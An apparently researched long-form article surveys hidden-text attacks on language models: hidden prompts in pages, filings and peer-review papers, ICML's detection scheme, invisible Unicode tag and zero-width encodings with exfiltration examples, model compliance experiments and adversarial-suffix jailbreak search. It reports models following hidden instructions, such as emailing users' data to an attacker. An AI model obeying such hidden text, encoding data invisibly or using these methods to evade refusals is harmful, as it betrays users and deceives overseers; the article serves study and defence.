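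Four out of 26 is 15 per cent, which is not directly comparable with the 8 per cent. The 15 per cent is the share of models that failed on one carefully made page, whereas Khodayari and colleagues measured the share of trials across 100 instructions, most of them crude. A demand for random numbers has nothing to do with summarising a page, so a model has good reason to ignore it. But paying for the licence key looked like a step in the agent's programming task, and the agent had the means to pay and had been told to work independently.

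Zscaler tested a second page, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text describing it as the official site. No model accepted the page when the genuine site was available for comparison. When it wasn't available, GPT-5.4 accepted the page in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

Xiong and colleagues obtained much higher rates with their altered fonts, which they used to hide instructions for models to include a company slogan or a political view in their answers. The slogan instruction succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with PDFs and 47 per cent with web pages, and the political instruction in 63 and 20 per cent. Repeating the instruction many times raised its success rate from 10 per cent to as much as 50 per cent. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old.

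In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet access to a Gmail account and hid a request to email details from the user's chat to an attacker. When the request was for people's names, a blunt version succeeded in half of the trials, and a version disguised as the user's own backup succeeded in up to 92 per cent. For social security numbers, the blunt version never worked and the disguised one worked in 20 per cent of trials. In their statistical analysis, only the sensitivity of the data had a reliable effect, although they call the wording decisive.

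### Hidden facts and hidden tasks

Hidden text can mislead a model without giving it an instruction, and often does so more reliably than text that gives one. In October 2026, Li hid a false claim about a security certificate in a Word report and asked four chat assistants to summarise the file. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot repeated the claim in all ten trials, and ChatGPT in none. Across these four assistants and four coding agents, the hidden claim succeeded in 65 per cent of trials.

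A spreadsheet with no hidden text worked even better. One cell stored the number 1,000,000, and an ordinary formatting rule made Excel display it in thousands, as $1,000. The assistants and agents reported the stored number in 88 per cent of trials.

Training models to distrust commands in retrieved material helps little here, because a false certificate looks like any other statement in the report, and a model that repeats it is doing what the user asked. Measuring only how often models obey hidden commands therefore understates how much hidden text can affect their answers.

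*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a case of hidden text that falls between a fact and a command. Howard used two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same, each with five questions and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth question, to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and instructions for AI systems, including requests to identify the model and to reproduce a phrase from *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

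Both ignored the instructions but solved the sixth question, correctly factoring it as (t − 3)(t − 8) = 0 to get 3 and 8. With the ordinary version, neither added a sixth answer. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not as instructions. Howard argues that the hidden text still changed the task, because the user had asked for answers to a quiz that had five questions on the page.

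One could also defend the assistants, since the user wanted a complete answer sheet for the attached file, the question was in the file, and both assistants mentioned that it was not on the printed page. A teacher who read the answer sheet would have found out about the hidden text, while most readers of the false certificate would not have. Howard ran each version only once with each assistant, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

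### Hidden instructions in messages to people

Some documents are addressed to a particular person, whose software may process them first. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes emails that the security company Barracuda analysed. Each contained a password-protected attachment to tempt the recipient. Each also contained hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, so a recipient who had overlooked it might then open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

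*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in a Connecticut court filing in the summer of 2026. The instructions, in white 3-point type, told any AI model that processed the document to agree with the filing. Some researchers have hidden prompts for AI reviewers in their papers in much the same way. Someone at the court found the hidden text after noticing that the filing had more white space than the plaintiff's earlier ones. The court does not use AI to process documents.

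The judge, Walter Spader Jr., sanctioned the plaintiff anyway, for sending a secret message along with the visible one. Courts depend on arguments being made openly, so that the other side can answer them, and Spader compared the hidden text to an automated agent communicating secretly with a juror. He did not object to litigants using AI, and wrote that it could help people who can't afford a lawyer.

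The plaintiff told Koebler that the filing was an audit of the court's systems, since the instruction would do nothing if the court used no AI and would reveal any AI it did use. That explanation leaves out the possibility that an AI system would obey the instruction. A clerk would then have received a summary slanted towards the plaintiff, with no sign of why, and the other side would have had no visible argument to answer.

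## Hidden prompts in peer review and the question of deception

The Connecticut judge objected to a filing that carried a second message for machines. Scientists have argued about the same practice since 2025. Their case is harder because the organisers of two large conferences have also hidden messages in papers.

Before accepting a paper, a conference sends it to several other researchers for peer review. They list its strengths and weaknesses and give it a score. The work is unpaid, and some reviewers hand it to a language model, often against the rules. An author who suspects this can hide a message to the model in the paper.

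### Requests for praise

Andrew Gelman, in *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traced the idea of hiding prompts in papers to influence AI reviewers to a November 2024 post by Jonathan Lorraine and a paper the next month by Rui Ye and colleagues, all of whom wanted to expose the weakness. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were exploiting it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv and counted 18 papers with hidden prompts, in white or microscopic type. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, including some trivial weaknesses for the model to mention. Much of the wording was identical, so authors probably copied it from one another. The count is a minimum, because Lin could find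 only papers whose authors had left the prompt in the public copy.

It isn't clear that the prompts worked. Lin cites experiments in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But when *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested wording from the real papers, the model gave a very high rating with or without it. The model also listed weaknesses despite being told not to. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user asked for critical comments.

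In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025), Nil Mamano interviews an author who had hidden such a prompt. The author was fairly sure that a model had written a review that led to an earlier paper's rejection, and the editors had not found another reviewer. The author compared hiding the prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, which harms nobody unless someone breaks the rules.

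Hot sauce in a stolen lunch exposes the thief, but a hidden request for praise doesn't expose a reviewer who used a language model, since an impressed reader could also write a glowing review. Lin argues that a genuine trap would ask for something of no benefit to the author, such as a review of a different paper. Mamano's interviewee would now choose a neutral prompt, but pointed out that a reviewer who noticed an obvious trap could easily avoid it. The analogy also leaves out the other authors, who are competing for the same places and have done nothing wrong.

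The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded on 11 July 2025 with a statement in its *Publication Ethics* that classed hidden prompts meant to obtain a favourable review as scientific misconduct. Reviewers were not allowed to use models that year, but ICML still held the author at fault, comparing them to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. The organisers had found a handful of such prompts in accepted papers. Because the conference was about a week away, they let the papers stand, but they reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board. In the same statement, ICML accepted hidden prompts that detect whether reviewers are using models.

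### The ICML 2026 scheme

For 2026, ICML offered reviewers two policies. Policy A prohibited language models. Policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to follow Policy A. On the review form, ICML also asked reviewers to confirm that they had followed their policy and warned that a breach could get their own submissions rejected.

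*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model that reviewed the paper to include them. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases.

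The random draw protects innocent reviewers. A detector that looked for phrases typical of models would repeatedly accuse anyone who naturally writes that way. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, whose method ICML adapted, avoid this by making the choice of phrase independent of how anybody writes. Suppose the dictionary has N phrases, and a reviewer who has not seen the hidden text happens to use k of them. The chance that a phrase drawn for that paper is one of the k is

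k ÷ N

With two phrases, the chance is far smaller. The dictionary contains 170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion possible pairs. A review that happened to contain five of the phrases would contain ten of those pairs, so the chance that it included the pair drawn for its paper would be about 1 in 1.4 billion.

A conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, which makes at least one false match more likely. Adding up the chances of a false match for all the reviews gives an upper limit on that probability. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging any Policy A review. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, also ran the method on 38,050 human-written reviews from another conference and got no false positives.

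At ICML, the method flagged 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked each flagged review to make sure that the reviewer was not simply reporting the hidden text. Authors had to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, normally one of themselves, and 398 of the 506 had this role. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed from the reviewer pool 51 people who had used models in more than half of their reviews.

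### What a match shows, and whom the method misses

A match is strong evidence that a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and used its output. It does not show how much of the review the model wrote, whether the review was good, or what the reviewer intended. Agarwal and colleagues draw no conclusion about quality or intentions, and they did not need one, because any use of a model broke Policy A. The penalty is harder to defend, since co-authors lost a paper because someone else broke the policy. But ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that reviewers who committed misconduct could lose every paper they had submitted.

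The method misses a reviewer who asks a model for criticisms and rewrites them in their own words, or who finds the phrases and deletes them. It also fails if the model ignores the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80 per cent of the time. Rao and colleagues had reached 98.6 per cent with their best set-up, which asked older models to insert a made-up citation. More than 94 per cent of their marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them.

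The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum. Dividing by 0.8 gives about 1,000, but that allows only for models that ignored the instruction, and nobody knows how many reviewers hid their use of a model. The figure of 1 per cent is also low because it is a share of all reviews, including those written under Policy B, against which ICML took no action. The share of Policy A reviews that broke the rule must have been higher.

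### The dispute at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid text in papers in 2026, under different reviewing rules from ICML's. NeurIPS (2026) planned an experiment in which each reviewer could use a model supplied by the conference for some papers and no model for the rest. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the hidden text contained instructions for models to use telltale phrases.

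Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and this made some of the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, and changed his mind only after finding them in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit. NeurIPS told reviewers who contacted it not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who marked a paper down without contacting it would not have received that message. Auer suspects that this happened to others.

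His mistake was reasonable, because NeurIPS forbids authors from injecting prompts and nothing in the text showed who had written it. ICML had reduced the risk of this mistake by telling reviewers to report a suspected injection and review the rest of the paper as normal.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the review copy of her own paper. If the phrases were also the same each time, ICML's calculation would not apply, because it depends on phrases being drawn at random separately for each paper. One of the phrases The Transmitter quotes is "The claims of the paper", which many people might write. NeurIPS would not discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

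Auer also made a broader complaint, that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Ben Recht had made a similar criticism of ICML in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), calling its scheme a sting operation and objecting to the assumption that everyone is cheating. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led its use at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had shown overwhelming support because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text. Authors who have waited months for a verdict also have an interest in trust, and a reviewer who breaks a promise to read their paper damages that trust more directly than a hidden phrase does.

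### Is the reader deceived?

The argument against all such text is that it deceives readers, whatever its purpose, because they are entitled to know what a document says and part of it is hidden from them while they believe they are seeing all of it.

Reviewers are entitled to know only what is relevant to judging the paper. ICML's two phrases were irrelevant to that judgement, and they changed nothing for a Policy A reviewer who kept the agreement. A request for praise is relevant, because an author's attempt to rig the review is a reason to reject the paper. The NeurIPS text also became relevant once Auer saw it and could not tell whose it was. The argument overlooks authors' own claim to have their papers reach reviewers as they wrote them. The review copy of Atito's paper contained instructions she had not written, and a reviewer might have held them against her.

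Prior notice weakens the claim that the reader has a false belief. Passengers who have been told that plain-clothes inspectors ride the buses do not know who the inspectors are, but nobody has deceived them about the possibility. ICML gave this general kind of notice. It accepted detection prompts in its 2025 statement, and on 14 February 2026, two days into the reviewing period, it told reviewers that it would not penalise authors who used them. However, its policy on language models set out the rules and penalties without mentioning hidden text. Organisers may fear that fuller notice would help people evade the check. But ICML still caught 506 people even though its method was public for almost the whole reviewing period, so a conference can announce that it hides text without making the check ineffective, even if it keeps the phrases secret.

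Consent also matters. People can agree to have information withheld from them, as patients do in a drug trial with a placebo. ICML's reviewers agreed to a rule and to penalties for breaking it, which is not quite the same as agreeing to a hidden test. Still, a reviewer who broke the rule has little ground to complain about how the organisers found out.

Policy B reviewers have a better complaint. They were allowed to give papers to a model and to polish their reviews with one, but ICML put the instruction in every paper. The model, following an instruction the reviewers could not see, could have added two irrelevant phrases to the honest reviews they sent to the authors. ICML did not punish these reviewers, but their reviews might have been altered even though they had broken no rule.

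An editorial, *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* (2026), objects that authors and organisers used the same technique, and that both wrote to a machine to bypass the human reviewer. ICML distinguishes them by purpose. Its ethics rules define prompt injection as text inserted with the intention of manipulating language models, but the organisers' text also fits that definition. A better distinction is their effect on the decision about the paper. A request for praise misleads the editors about the paper's merits, whereas a detection prompt gives them accurate information about how someone reviewed it. The organisers can also announce their scheme and still run it, but an author who announced a request for praise would defeat the point of hiding it.

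Site owners who hide text to deter crawlers are harder to classify. Many have good reason to want more than a robots.txt file, which a crawler can ignore. *Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) adds invisible characters to a page, so that visitors see the same words but a model that condenses the page loses much of the information. In tests with GitHub Copilot and LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, the accuracy of later work based on the condensed text fell by up to 59.7 per cent.

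A visitor who reads such a page loses nothing, and the owner owes little to a company whose crawler has ignored a clear refusal. But the characters also damage the summary an assistant writes for a visitor who is free to read the page, and that visitor gets no warning. A visible notice that AI summaries of the page are unreliable would correct the false belief, but giving notice would hurt the site owner more than it hurt ICML. Wang assumes that the crawler's operator does not know about the protection and does not clean the text, and a notice would give the operator a reason to start cleaning it. A hidden request to leave the page alone, which many sites already use, protects the owner less but treats the visitor better, because an assistant that complies can tell the visitor that it has not read the page.

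## Characters that have no visible form

The characters that Wang added to web pages to spoil AI summaries are part of the text, as letters are, but software draws nothing for them. They don't depend on styling, fonts or hidden layers to stay invisible. Anyone who copies a sentence from such a page copies the characters too, and may paste them into an email or a chatbot without noticing.

### What the invisible characters are for

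Unicode includes these characters because some text needs them to display correctly. Thai has no visible spaces between words, so a writer can insert a zero-width space to show where a line may break. In Persian, some letters that would normally join have to stay apart, and a zero-width non-joiner separates them. A writer can use a zero-width joiner to request a connection instead. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes both characters as requests, which layout software may ignore.

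A variation selector picks a version of the character before it, such as the emoji form of the # sign or a particular form of a Chinese character. It affects the display only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium has listed. Software should ignore it in any other combination.

The Unicode Consortium introduced the 97 tag characters to label the language of a passage, deprecated them in version 5.1 of the standard, and restored all but one in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for use in emoji. The flag of England, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by invisible tag versions of the letters "gbeng" and a tag that ends the sequence.

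The Unicode Consortium recommends that software draw a box or other placeholder for a letter it doesn't support, since a blank would suggest that nothing was there. For most unsupported invisible characters, it recommends showing nothing. Some of these characters control how letters join in Persian. A word with a wrong join is still readable, and a box in the middle of it would be a nuisance. The same rule allows a text to contain a long run of invisible characters with no visible sign of them.

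### Writing with invisible characters

The tag characters copy ASCII, an older code for English letters, digits and punctuation whose numbers Unicode kept. Programmers usually write code points in base 16 after "U+", with A to F as the digits for 10 to 15. In that notation, the letter h is U+0068 and i is U+0069. Each tag character lies at a fixed distance from the character it copies:

tag character = ASCII character + E0000

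In Unicode tag characters, "hi" becomes U+E0068 U+E0069. Most programs display nothing for this pair, and subtracting E0000 from each recovers the word. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* describes a file that the linguist Mark Liberman posted in October 2024. The file appeared to contain only a pair of square brackets, but the blog's name was written between them in tag characters. Several readers saw gibberish instead because their software had misidentified the file's encoding.

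Invisible writing doesn't need a copy of the alphabet. Two characters are enough, one for 0 and one for 1, because computers store all text as binary digits:

h = 64 + 32 + 8 = 104 = 01101000

i = 64 + 32 + 8 + 1 = 105 = 01101001

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested language models on text encoded in binary, with the zero-width space as 0 and the zero-width non-joiner as 1. In this encoding, "hi" takes 16 invisible characters. *Sneaky Bits*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, uses two invisible mathematical symbols instead and shows that the method also works for Chinese text and emoji.

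A larger set of characters makes the message shorter. If there are k characters to choose from, each carries log₂ k binary digits, so a byte of eight digits takes

8 ÷ log₂ k characters

Encoding one byte takes eight invisible characters if the encoding uses two distinct characters, but only one if it uses 256, the number of variation selectors in Unicode. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker could use variation selectors to attach a malicious prompt to an ordinary smiling face emoji. A filter that blocks only tag characters would miss both encodings.

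### How the characters reach a model

Invisible characters usually survive publication on the web and the cleaning of training data. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested 130 of them. All 130 could be recovered from pages on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, although the source code of some pages contained them in escaped form. PDFs preserved at most 20, depending on the font and the viewer. Of six published procedures for cleaning training data, only one removed any of the characters, and it removed seven.

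Tokenizers rarely drop them either. Nine of the ten that Li and colleagues tested produced tokens for all 130, and the tenth ignored six. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, about half of the characters took four tokens each. Many tokenizers fall back on a character's bytes when their vocabulary has no entry for it, and a tag character takes four bytes in UTF-8:

tag h = 243, 160, 129, 168

tag i = 243, 160, 129, 169

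The last byte increases by one from h to i, as the letters' own code points do. This pattern holds through the lower-case alphabet, and a model that had seen enough examples could learn it.

This explanation of how models came to read tag characters is conjecture, but experiments have established that the tokens reach many models and that some models act on them. Rehberger guessed in January 2024 that the training data had contained such characters, and the cleaning results make this plausible. Li and colleagues also showed that training can teach a model to reproduce invisible text. They put invisible marks in documents, fine-tuned models on those documents and then gave the models the first part of a mark. The models often completed it, which let the researchers detect the use of marked documents in 96.7 per cent of cases with no false positives. However, a model can do this by memorising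 the sequence, without linking it to any text it spells.

Cisco cites another explanation, from Rich Harang, that the tokenizer splits each tag character into a tag and the original letter, so the model only has to ignore the tags. The byte encoding doesn't support this, because an ordinary h is the single byte 104, which is not among the four bytes of its tag version. The model still has to learn which letter each tag character stands for.

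A model may also receive the characters and not follow the instruction they encode. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tested a tool that lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment, much as the ICML organisers did in papers. Two of the models they examined, both from Alibaba, received the tag characters, but Qwen3-235B followed the instruction in every trial and the older Qwen2.5-72B never did.

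### A channel that runs both ways

Researchers were using invisible characters against language software before chatbots became popular. *Bad Characters*, a 2022 paper by Boucher and others, catalogued attacks that used invisible, reordered, deleted and look-alike characters to disrupt the software's processing of a text. In 2024, researchers discovered that a model could read a hidden sentence and follow the instructions in it.

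On 11 January 2024 Riley Goodside, who had posted some of the first prompt injections in 2022, shared text containing an instruction written in tag characters. Pasting it into ChatGPT made the model generate a picture with the image generator DALL-E. A few days later, Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* showed that a model could also write hidden text. Rehberger built a chatbot that wrote tag characters on request, and a decoder recovered the message from its apparently empty reply.

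If a model can write invisible characters, attackers can use them to extract information as well as to give the model instructions. An attacker might inject an instruction for an assistant to encode private data in invisible characters and add them to a link. A user who clicked the link would send the data to the attacker without seeing it. Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft Copilot, and Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August 2024. People who approve an assistant's messages before it sends them face the same risk, since the messages may contain text they can't see.

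### Graves's experiment

Graves tested how often models obey invisible instructions and what makes them more likely to do so. Each test hid an instruction between the first two words of one of 30 trivia questions. The instruction, written in either zero-width binary or tag characters, told the model to give a wrong answer. Five models from two companies answered the questions, with and without a tool for running Python code.

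The system prompt also varied in how much help it gave. Models received no hint in one condition, a notice that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction in another, and the full decoding rules in a third. The fourth condition kept the full rules but changed the hidden text to a demand to ignore all previous instructions. The experiment produced 8,308 outputs, including those for control questions with nothing hidden in them. Graves counted a model as complying only if it gave the hidden answer and not the visible one.

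| Model | Without tools | With tools | Effect of tools (h) | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 1.16 | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 1.07 | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.37 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.87 | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The first two columns of percentages average over both encodings, and the last two average over runs with and without tools. All of them average over the hints. The measure h compares two proportions in a way that gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 per cent:

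h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large, and the effect is larger than that for four of the five models. Tools help because they let a model decode the text with a short program. The replies that complied typically contained code to subtract the offset or turn binary digits into letters.

Hints mattered as much as tools. They raised compliance by up to 95 percentage points for one combination of model and encoding. With both tools and hints, Opus followed instructions in tag characters every time. Without either, no model complied in more than 1.1 per cent of trials. With tools but no hints, compliance ranged from 0 to 11 per cent. Six of the eight combinations of encoding and hint level included a hint, so the rates in the table are weak evidence of how a model would respond to invisible text without one.

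Graves therefore treats the hinted results as a measure of capability and the unhinted ones as a measure of spontaneous risk. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page or email can't add decoding rules to the system prompt, though one who also controls the description of a tool the model uses might be able to. Even the lower figures aren't entirely reassuring, because an attacker who sends thousands of emails can benefit from a method that works one time in ten.

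With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 per cent of the instructions in zero-width binary but almost none in tag characters. Of Anthropic's models, Opus and Sonnet did better with tag characters than with zero-width binary, while Haiku did slightly worse. Graves suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokenizers represent the characters differently, and describes this as a hypothesis to test.

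A filter is a more likely explanation for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o's tokenizer produced tokens for all the characters that Li and colleagues tried. But when they asked ChatGPT to repeat text containing the 130 characters, it returned 32, or 33 if the text was in a file. With the file, 97 characters were missing, which is the number of tag characters, as expected if OpenAI's software removed that block and left the rest. Rehberger also reports that several vendors have fixed the problem in their APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use a model. Graves used the API, so the tag characters may never have reached GPT-5.2.

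Compared with the milder wording, the demand to ignore all previous instructions seemed to lower Opus's compliance from 32.0 to 23.9 per cent and raise Sonnet's from 43.7 to 59.6 per cent. But the comparison is uneven, because the demand always came with the full decoding rules, while the figures for the milder wording average over all the hint levels, including no hint. Sonnet's rise may therefore be due to the hints, and the demand probably lowered Opus's compliance by more than the figures show.

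### What models did in August 2026

Aiersilan and colleagues obtained much higher compliance rates without any hints. On 5 August 2026 they gave models school assignments in which tag characters spelled out a harmless instruction to open the reply with a reminder about academic honesty and end it with a code word. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed it in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of the instruction, which the researchers attribute to a filter. Claude Opus 5 read the instruction but did not follow it, and instead warned the user that the message contained hidden instructions and summarised them.

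Newer models don't fully explain the difference from Graves's results. Aiersilan and colleagues also rate Claude 4 as complying in every trial, although that rating draws partly on other people's reports. In their test, a model could follow the hidden instruction and still complete the assignment. In Graves's test, following the hidden text meant giving a wrong answer to a plain question, and a reply containing both answers did not count. A low score there could mean that a model favored the visible question as easily as that it couldn't read the hidden one. The unprompted risk is probably greatest when the hidden instruction asks for something extra that doesn't interfere with the user's request.

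Invisible text can override visible text. In some trials, the researchers added a visible instruction not to include any reminders or closing lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the invisible instruction in all six trials and Grok in five, while the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible one every time. A warning to disregard instructions inside the pasted material worked much better, but a user would have to suspect such instructions already to add it.

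### Who should fix it

Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, reported the problem in Gemini to Google in September 2025, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the researcher's own account under the name vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation titled "Meeting", whose title Gemini read to the recipient as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link, even if the recipient had not accepted the invitation.

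Google declined to treat this as a security flaw. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person into doing something harmful. This is partly right, since the false organiser does no damage until somebody believes it, and people can lie in visible invitations too. But the recipient of a visible lie might notice an odd name or address. In this attack, the calendar looks normal and the user's own assistant gives the false details.

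Google's argument also depends on the assistant only passing on information. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant is summarising an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the inbox. If it obeys, the attacker has tricked only the assistant. Whether the flaw is "only" social engineering therefore depends on what the assistant can do without asking the user, and companies keep expanding what it can do.

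Amazon advises developers who build products with language models to remove tag characters from text, or block messages containing them, before the model receives anything. Removing them turns a few flag emoji into plain black flags. Under this approach, every developer has to solve the same problem separately, and some won't know it exists. A filter run by the model's provider would protect all of their products at once. Such a filter makes the most sense for tag characters, which have hardly any legitimate use outside those flags. Zero-width characters are harder to filter this way, because removing them all would damage Persian text, and a developer may know better than the provider what its users write.

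Others would make the invisible characters visible to people. Liberman thought it would be safer for browsers to display tag characters as gibberish. In March 2026 the Unicode Consortium's properties and algorithms group made a similar proposal in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis, Scherer and colleagues, 2026). Software would draw a placeholder for any invisible character that is out of place, such as a tag character outside a valid flag. The group cites prompt injection as one reason. Most binary messages would show up too, since the proposal treats an invisible character that repeats the one before it as almost always misplaced.

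Under this rule, the English flag and a properly placed joiner would look as they do now, while a hidden sentence would appear as a row of boxes. A reader could not read the sentence but would know that something was there. The rule would not help the recipient of the calendar invitation if Gemini read it aloud before they looked at it. The draft summary of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0* (2026), planned for September 2026, lists new requirements for variation selectors but does not mention tag characters.

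## Strings that people can see but cannot read

Some strings look unreadable even on a screen that displays every character correctly instead of showing boxes. They consist of half-words, brackets, scraps of computer code and words from several languages, with no connecting grammar. A person who finds one in a message may take it for a copying error, but when it follows certain requests, it can make a model give an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give.

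### What the search looks for

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and at first people got round the refusals by carefully constructing scenarios by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that automates this work by searching for an adversarial suffix, a string that changes a model's behaviour when added to the end of a request.

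The program needs a target it can measure. It could aim for one particular harmful answer, but most requests have many possible answers, and a suffix that produced one of them would be useless for other requests. Zou and colleagues aimed instead for the first few words of the reply, an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. A model that has written such an opening usually goes on to supply the answer, because that is the likeliest continuation. The program tries to make this number as small as possible:

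loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

The loss is about 6.9 if the model gives the opening a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 0.7 if the probability is 1 in 2.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, far too many for any computer to check. There are about a million ways to change a single token in one suffix. The program uses the model's weights to estimate which of these changes would lower the loss most, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. To find a suffix that works widely, it adds up the losses for many requests and several models.

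The formula doesn't reward grammar or sense. A readable suffix would work if it lowered the loss, but readable strings are a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁴ possible strings. Their oddness makes the suffixes this method produces easier to catch with a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable.

### What the pieces do

The noise has some structure. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied it with harmless text in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They recorded how the open model Pythia-6.9B continued passages of ordinary English, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They found 208 such prompts and analyzed them.

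In 73 per cent of the prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the output. These tokens were probably padding, because the search had to fill ten places. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it often led naturally into the continuation. Of the other tokens, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually similar in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

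The prompts were more than lists of keywords, because shuffling the tokens ruined the effect even when the last token stayed in place. Ordinary English prompts behaved in much the same way. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61 per cent of the tokens in an ordinary English prompt without changing the model's continuation. They conclude that the strange prompts work through the same processes as normal language.

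*Unnatural language processing* (2023) examines models' internal activity and reaches a different conclusion. It reports fairly deep differences between machine-generated and human prompts at every stage of processing, and suggests that models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. The two findings are compatible, since the effects of two prompts can depend on their last words and keywords in similar ways even if the prompts produce different activity inside the model. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) finds that, by a statistical measure, such prompts are more orderly than random tokens and less orderly than English. Prompts meant to reproduce passages from Wikipedia often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", although the passages did not.

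A nonsense prompt can even work better than an English one. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) measured a small model's loss on the continuation "to change the world". The loss was 5.91 after an English opening about the power of writing, and only 4.60 after a jumble that the search had found. But such prompts are fragile. Small changes usually destroy the effect, whereas an English sentence normally still works with a spelling mistake.

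### Transfer between models

The search needs a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main models. Surprisingly, withholding the weights did not always protect these models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using small open models, then tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded in up to 84 per cent of cases with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 per cent with Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1 per cent with Claude. One possible reason for the difference is that Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled OpenAI's models more closely than Anthropic's.

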